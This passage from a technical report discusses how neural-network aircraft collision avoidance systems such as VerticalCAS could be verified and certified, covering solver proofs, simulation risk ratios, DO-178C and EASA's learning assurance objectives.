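If the solver proves that no state in the region meets this weaker condition, the result also holds for the rounded network. However, the margin makes the proof harder near a switching boundary, where VerticalCAS already has trouble.

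The solver itself can also make mistakes, through rounding or bugs. A version of Marabou can write checkable proofs, which address both. In the earlier query about whether $y = |x|$ can reach 0.5 while $x$ is at most 0.4, one case is that $x$ is not negative, so $y = x$. Adding $y \ge 0.5$ to $-x \ge -0.4$ gives $y - x \ge 0.1$, which contradicts $y = x$. The proof for this case only has to list the inequalities for the checker to add.

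For a larger network, the proof is a tree of ReLU cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. For each branch, a checker multiplies the constraints by the multipliers, adds them using exact fractions and confirms that the result is a contradiction, without repeating the search. The query must already include a margin for on-board rounding.

### Controllers that see images

VerticalCAS receives a few numbers that describe the encounter, so its safe region is a set of combinations of their values. A camera-based controller receives pixels instead. TaxiNet, a research network for taxiing aircraft, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading error.

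The safety requirement is easy to state in terms of position, because the aircraft must stay on the runway. But nobody has a formula for the images the camera might produce when the aircraft is three metres left of centre, in every kind of light and weather. A proof that allows each pixel to change slightly establishes only local robustness, and a shadow across the runway can change many pixels by a lot.

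Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second network to produce plausible runway images from the aircraft's position and a few extra variables. They joined this generator to the controller to form a single network with few inputs, and existing tools could then prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so it excludes wet runways if the generator cannot produce images of them.

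The same difficulty would arise in collision avoidance if a network used camera images to find aircraft without transponders. The safe regions could still be used to check the advisory, but only after some other part of the system had worked out the other aircraft's position from the images.

### How engineers measure safety in operation

Simulation replaces fixed assumptions with estimated probabilities from an *encounter model*, a statistical description of how aircraft behave when they are close together. Researchers built the models behind ACAS X from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. One part of the model generates the starting positions and speeds, and another generates each following second of flight. Some models generate both flight paths together because a controller's instructions often affect both aircraft, while models for aircraft flying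 by sight without a controller generate each path separately.

Engineers then run the same encounters with and without the collision avoidance system. The *risk ratio* is

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})}.$$

A ratio of 0.1 means that the system cuts the expected number of NMACs by 90%, and a ratio above 1 means that it causes more NMACs than it prevents. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it and about 62 if both have it and respond. These correspond to ratios of about 0.13 and 0.016.

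NMACs are so rare that most plain simulation runs don't produce one. Importance sampling generates dangerous encounters more often and gives each a smaller weight. If a type of encounter makes up one in a million real encounters but one in a hundred simulated ones, each simulated NMAC of that type counts as 1/10,000 of an NMAC. Adaptive stress testing instead uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures.

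The result depends heavily on the pilot model. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters with four pilot models, ranging from one in which every pilot complies to one that calculates the chance of compliance from the details of each encounter. The estimated risk rose with each more realistic model, even when average compliance stayed the same. Average compliance doesn't reflect the fact that pilots were less likely to respond in encounters where the risk without TCAS was high.

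The *alert rate* measures how often the system interrupts flights that would have been safe anyway. Without it, a designer could lower the risk ratio by making the system alert in almost every encounter. Engineers also count reversals and advisories that send the ownship through the intruder's altitude. Flight tests check the simulations against real aircraft, but on a small scale. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major test campaigns and later spent nine months flying the system around the United States.

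### Why a proof and a risk ratio can disagree

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an encounter model produces a million encounters, of which 10,000 would end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without a collision avoidance system. Half of these 10,000 encounters satisfy the assumptions of a proof. The other half violate them, for example because the pilot responds late or the intruder manoeuvres. System A has a proof that no NMAC occurs when the assumptions hold. System B has failed the same check.

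| | NMACs when the assumptions hold | NMACs when they fail | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| System A | 0 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| System B | 50 | 950 | 0.10 |

System B has one-third the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) of the other system because it copes better with imperfect pilots and intruders, but a certifier who looked only at the proof would choose the other system.

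The calculation can be written as

$$\text{risk ratio} = (1 - q)\, r_{\text{in}} + q\, r_{\text{out}},$$

where $q$ is the share of the original NMACs that fall outside the assumptions, and $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are the risk ratios inside and outside them. The proof shows that $r_{\text{in}}$ is zero for System A. It gives no information about $q$ or $r_{\text{out}}$, and the compliance data suggest that $q$ is not small.

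Suppose that System B's 50 NMACs all come from slow overtaking encounters that would have been harmless without it. The million encounters include only 50 of this kind, and System B turns every one into an NMAC. A simulation of 10,000 encounters would probably contain none of them. If a new type of aircraft makes slow overtaking happen in one encounter in a hundred, System B causes about 10,000 NMACs per million encounters from this fault alone, and its risk ratio rises to about 1.1. System A still causes none in those encounters, because its proof holds however often each state occurs.

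*Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) argues that frequent false alarms help explain why pilots don't respond as designers expect. Julian and Kochenderfer made HorizontalCAS provably safe under slightly looser turn limits by having it alert more often. In service, the extra alerts might lead more pilots to ignore the system, which would increase $q$. Neither the proof nor a simulation with a fixed pilot model would detect that increase.

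## What aviation regulators require and where proofs fit

Regulators approve equipment for an aircraft, not a network or a solver's result. The manufacturer has to show how each piece of evidence relates to the ways the equipment could cause harm. For ordinary airborne software, manufacturers usually do this with DO-178C, a standard that US and European regulators accept.

### From hazards to code

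Engineers first list the ways a function can fail. The worst effect of a failure sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how thoroughly their tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | every condition, shown to affect its decision independently |
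| B | Hazardous | 69 | every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | no requirement |
| E | None | 0 | no requirement |

At the higher levels, developers refine the system's requirements into software requirements, then into detailed requirements that programmers can code from directly, and finally into code. They trace each step in both directions to ensure that every requirement is implemented and all code traces back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. If some code doesn't run during testing, a test or requirement is missing, or the code is unnecessary.

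Regulators do not assign a failure rate to the software itself. A program that makes a mistake on some input will make it every time it receives that input, so its faults come from design errors rather than random wear. DO-178C therefore relies on the rigour of the development process.

Manufacturers normally develop TCAS II software to Level B because a misleading advisory counts as a hazardous failure. A neural version of ACAS X would presumably need the same level.

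DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to replace some tests and reviews with formal proofs. They must show that the method is sound, that the mathematical model represents the software, and that each assumption holds. They still need tests on the real computer, because a proof about the code doesn't cover how the hardware behaves.

If a tool's output replaces a check and nobody verifies that output, the developers must also qualify the tool, which means showing that they can trust it. Qualifying a large, heavily optimised network verifier would be hard. If the verifier produced the checkable proofs described earlier, the developers could let it use any search method and qualify only the small program that checks the proofs.

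### Where a network breaks the chain

The code that runs a network is simple because every unit does the same arithmetic. One test input can execute every statement, and a few more can take each ReLU through both of its cases. These tests would meet the coverage target for Level B but check almost nothing about the advice, which depends on the roughly 11,000 numbers in the network.

No requirement explains why a particular parameter in a neural network is 0.37 and not 0.38. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a standard the two bodies are drafting, identifies this as the problem: people design ordinary software for other people to read, whereas a machine produces a network's detailed design, which nobody can trace directly to the system's purpose.

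The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to deal with this through *learning assurance*. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, adds a second dip to make a W. Developers specify and check the data, train the network and verify it. They then convert it into software for the aircraft and verify it again.

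Requirements tracing now stops at what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent, which is the network together with the ordinary software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The requirements at this level therefore matter a great deal, and they must be specific enough to check, which "give good advice" is not.

### A safe region as a requirement

Safeable regions can supply a requirement that someone can check. For VerticalCAS, the chain could look like this:

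1. The hazard is that the system's advice leads to an NMAC that other advice would have prevented.
2. The system must therefore give a safeable advisory whenever one exists.
3. For each advisory, a formula states where it is safeable in terms of the network's inputs.
4. A solver checks that the network never gives the advisory outside that region when a safeable alternative exists.

The individual weights still have no requirements, but the network as a whole now has one that covers every input.

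The solver provides *verification* by showing that the network meets the requirement. Engineers also need *validation*, which means showing that the requirement is the right one. The machine-checked proofs from Jeannin and colleagues are part of validation because they show that the regions prevent NMACs in the model. They don't protect against copying errors, though. If an engineer wrote the queries from the 2016 paper's formulas, which contain the misprint mentioned earlier, the solver could correctly prove that the network meets the wrong requirement.

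Validation also has to compare the model with real flying. The radar data on pilots who respond late or not at all are evidence against the current requirement, no matter how well a network meets it. The ACAS X designers' objection that the original safe regions were too restrictive to use was also evidence of this kind.

The requirement is also incomplete, because a system that interrupted every flight with safeable advisories would satisfy it. The manufacturer therefore needs separate requirements that limit nuisance alerts and reversals.

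EASA asks applicants to write down an *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the network is meant to work. A proof's assumptions naturally belong there, but the system can check only some of them in flight. Christensen and colleagues report that one EASA-funded project defined the domain for ACAS Xu by the ranges of the network's inputs, while other researchers included weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. The system can check input ranges. If a proof covers only level intruders, for example, the system can detect that an intruder is climbing and treat the guarantee as void. But it can't detect a late pilot response until after it has given the advisory.

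### The rules in late 2026

None of the new documents on learned components yet gives manufacturers a complete and settled route to approval.

EASA's 2024 paper, Issue 02, is guidance rather than law, although EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. It classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. VerticalCAS would be Level 1, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advisory and flies the manoeuvre. It would be Level 2 if an autopilot flew the manoeuvre under the pilot's supervision. An unmanned aircraft that avoided traffic without a supervising pilot would be Level 3, which Issue 02 does not cover.

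EASA (2026) has since released a Proposed Issue 03, which explores Level 3 and adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Its consultation closed on 12 August. The new version could matter for proposals such as Perotto's, which would learn a better policy by trial and error instead of copying the table.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is deliberately generic. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

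AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) gives the same timetable, but there is little sign that EASA has kept to it. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the first proposal and Proposed Issue 03 among its recent work but does not mention a second proposal.

The industry standard is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing it together since 2019, as ARP6983 and ED-324. Their first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. They planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which tracks the joint group's documents, still lists ED-324 as a draft and gives a new target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

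The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and favours starting with low-risk uses. It sets out principles but no objectives that an applicant could work through. Christensen and colleagues still cite it as the FAA's guidance in 2026, which is weak evidence that nothing more detailed had replaced it.

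### Which functions are open to learned components

For now, EASA will accept learned components only if they contain no Level A or B items. It says there is little operating experience with the guidance and no accepted way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. The draft standard has the same limit for airborne systems, but EASA's limit is stricter for ground systems, such as air traffic control software.

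If collision avoidance stays at Level B, neither document offers a way to certify a neural version of it, however good the proofs are.

Manufacturers can sometimes avoid such a limit by changing the system's architecture. In conventional practice, two independent items that check each other can each have a lower assurance level than the function they share. EASA does not allow this inside the AI/ML constituent, but it does allow the safety assessment to assign levels to whole constituents. A manufacturer might therefore put a conventional Level B monitor outside the constituent and argue that, with the monitor in place, a network fault has at most a major effect.

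That argument would be hard to complete for VerticalCAS. A monitor based on safeable regions can't help when no advisory is safeable, so the manufacturer would also have to show that the separate rule for those states works.

### What a proof contributes to EASA's objectives

Issue 02 contains dozens of objectives. These are the ones most relevant to a verified network:

| Objective | What the applicant must do | What a proof can contribute |
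|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | Put a number on how much worse the network may do in operation than in development | a violation rate of zero for the property proved; nothing about other errors |
| LM-10 | Verify the trained network against its requirements | coverage of every input, for requirements that someone can write as a formula |
| LM-12 | Verify stability under disturbances such as sensor noise | a guarantee wherever the advice should stay the same |
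| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | inputs that defeat the network, or a proof that a region contains none |
| IMP-06 | Show that conversion for the aircraft's computer has not harmed the network's properties | a limit on the difference between the two versions |
| IMP-11 | Verify the network once it is part of the constituent on the target computer | support for the tests, which EASA still considers necessary |
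| SA-01 | Carry out a safety assessment, with failure probabilities where required | nothing about how often the proof's assumptions fail |

EASA is most positive about proofs for IMP-06, where it expects applicants to need specific methods such as formal ones. For LM-13, it calls formal methods promising but says current research seems limited to local evaluations. This assessment is fair for networks that process images but too pessimistic for VerticalCAS, where solvers have checked regions spanning the full range of the network's inputs.

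The stability objective needs care because a useful collision avoidance policy has to switch advisories somewhere. EASA allows for this by asking applicants to define acceptable levels of stability in advance. An applicant could require a constant advisory only in states where a change would be harmful, but would first have to identify those states.

LM-04 illustrates the difference between statistical and formal evidence. One way to meet it comes from statistical learning theory, which limits the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. One of the formulas that EASA quotes is

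$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $d$ measures how flexible the type of network is, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong.

The VerticalCAS table that Christensen and colleagues used has 4,053,465 states for each previous advisory. If $d$ equals the network's 11,000 weights, which is probably too low for a deep network, and $\delta$ is 1%, the limit is about 13 percentage points. A network that matched the table in 98% of the training states could then be relied on to match it in only about 85% of new ones. The formula also assumes that the training states are random samples of what the system will meet in flight, but they come from a regular grid. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for neural networks.

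A proof that the network never gives an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists would show that the rate of this error is zero in both training and operation, so there would be no gap to estimate. This seems to satisfy the purpose of LM-04 for that one kind of error, though EASA has not said it would accept the argument.

EASA has commissioned work on methods for meeting these objectives. *ForMuLA*, a joint project with Collins Aerospace, looked at formal methods. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* page reports that these methods can help assess a network's stability, its robustness and whether it behaves as intended. These correspond closely to LM-12, LM-13 and LM-10 respectively. The project kept its discussion generic and recommended no particular tools. A manufacturer can therefore cite it in support of using proofs, but would still have to justify the solver, the properties and the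 regions.

The other project, MLEAP, is the source of the ACAS Xu design domain mentioned earlier. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* says the project aimed to recommend methods and tools for the requirements placed on learned components. It covered generalisation, robustness and whether the data are complete and representative. EASA's paper repeatedly refers to MLEAP for details, including on LM-04 and LM-13. The data questions are unusual for VerticalCAS because its training data are the score table itself. The table is complete on its own grid, but whether it represents real encounters depends on the model used to compute it.

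Proofs contribute little to several other parts of the paper, such as the objectives on human factors and explanations for pilots. EASA also wants applicants to record in-service data that show whether their design assumptions still hold. For a VerticalCAS proof, pilots' response times would be an obvious thing to record.

### Whether EASA demands a perfect network

Christensen and colleagues state in their abstract that EASA's guidelines require fully correct outputs across the whole discretised input space. But in their introduction, which is closer to Issue 02, they describe a safety net's built-in protection as exceeding EASA's requirements.

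EASA allows for some errors. It defines learning assurance as confidence that the constituent meets its requirements "at a specified level of performance". Applicants set acceptable error levels before training and must justify any discrepancies that verification finds. The safety assessment then converts the remaining errors into a probability of failure.

An example with invented numbers shows how that conversion works. Suppose a network gives a dangerous advisory in 1 of every 10,000 test encounters, and the applicant doubles this rate to allow for worse performance in operation. If an aircraft has one such encounter every 1,000 flight hours, the failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That exceeds the usual limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous failure on a large aircraft. If a monitor catches nine out of ten dangerous advisories, the rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is below the limit.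 EASA warns that such figures are averages, and admits that linking probabilities from machine learning to safety analysis is still difficult.

Christensen and colleagues set themselves the requirement that the network reproduce the table perfectly in every stored state. An applicant is free to do this, and LM-10 then requires the applicant to verify that the network meets the requirement. Christensen and colleagues' exhaustive comparison verifies this convincingly.

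Their claims about some other objectives are weaker. They say that checking every grid point also provides evidence of stability. But their system rounds its inputs, and near the ownship's altitude the VerticalCAS grid has steps of 25 ft. If an intruder is measured at 12 ft above the ownship, its relative altitude rounds to 0 ft, while 13 ft rounds to 25 ft. One foot of noise can therefore change the stored state and perhaps the advisory. The comparison shows that both advisories match the table, but it doesn't show that the change between them is acceptable.

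EASA also expects the test data to share no points with the training data, but a safety net uses the whole table for both. There is good reason for an exception because the aim is to memorise the table, but the applicant would need EASA to agree to it.

### What should count as sufficient evidence

Researchers and regulators disagree about what should persuade a certifier. Those who favour proving properties point to the gaps that testing leaves. Christensen and colleagues object that solvers have proved only selected properties, not agreement with the whole policy, and that the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. The computation matters less for networks as small as these. Solvers have proved only selected properties, but this is a weakness only if those properties leave out something dangerous.

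Christensen and colleagues prefer to build correctness into the architecture. With a safety net, the quality of the training affects how much memory the system needs, but not whether it meets its requirement. This appeals to certifiers because they no longer have to understand the network, but certification then depends entirely on the correctness of the table or, if the designers use a monitor, of the regions.

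In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat safety in machine learning more statistically, as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. This approach suits functions that nobody can fully specify, and regulators already rely on simulation for ACAS X. But showing that failures are rare takes a lot of evidence. To claim with 95% confidence that failures occur less than once in ten million hours, engineers need about 30 million hours without one. Simulation can supply that many, as it did in the European study of ACAS Xa, but the claim is then only as good as the encounter and pilot models. A proof depends on its assumptions in the same way.

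The most cautious position is to keep networks out of critical functions, as EASA does for now. This sacrifices very little for the vertical advisories, because ordinary compression already makes the tables small enough. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience grows. But a network could perform well for years in Level C functions and still be far too unreliable for collision avoidance, because the usual limit on major failures is a hundred times looser than the limit on hazardous failures.

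A literature review that Christensen and colleagues cite concludes that no single method is enough at every level of criticality. But when a network has only a few inputs, a certifier has good reason to ask for a proof as well as statistical evidence, because a solver can check the whole input space in hours. Simulation can then concentrate on pilots who respond late, bad measurements and manoeuvring intruders, which the proof leaves out. For a camera-based network, nobody can yet specify all the images a proof would have to cover, so the certifier would have to rely much more on testing or on a separate monitor.
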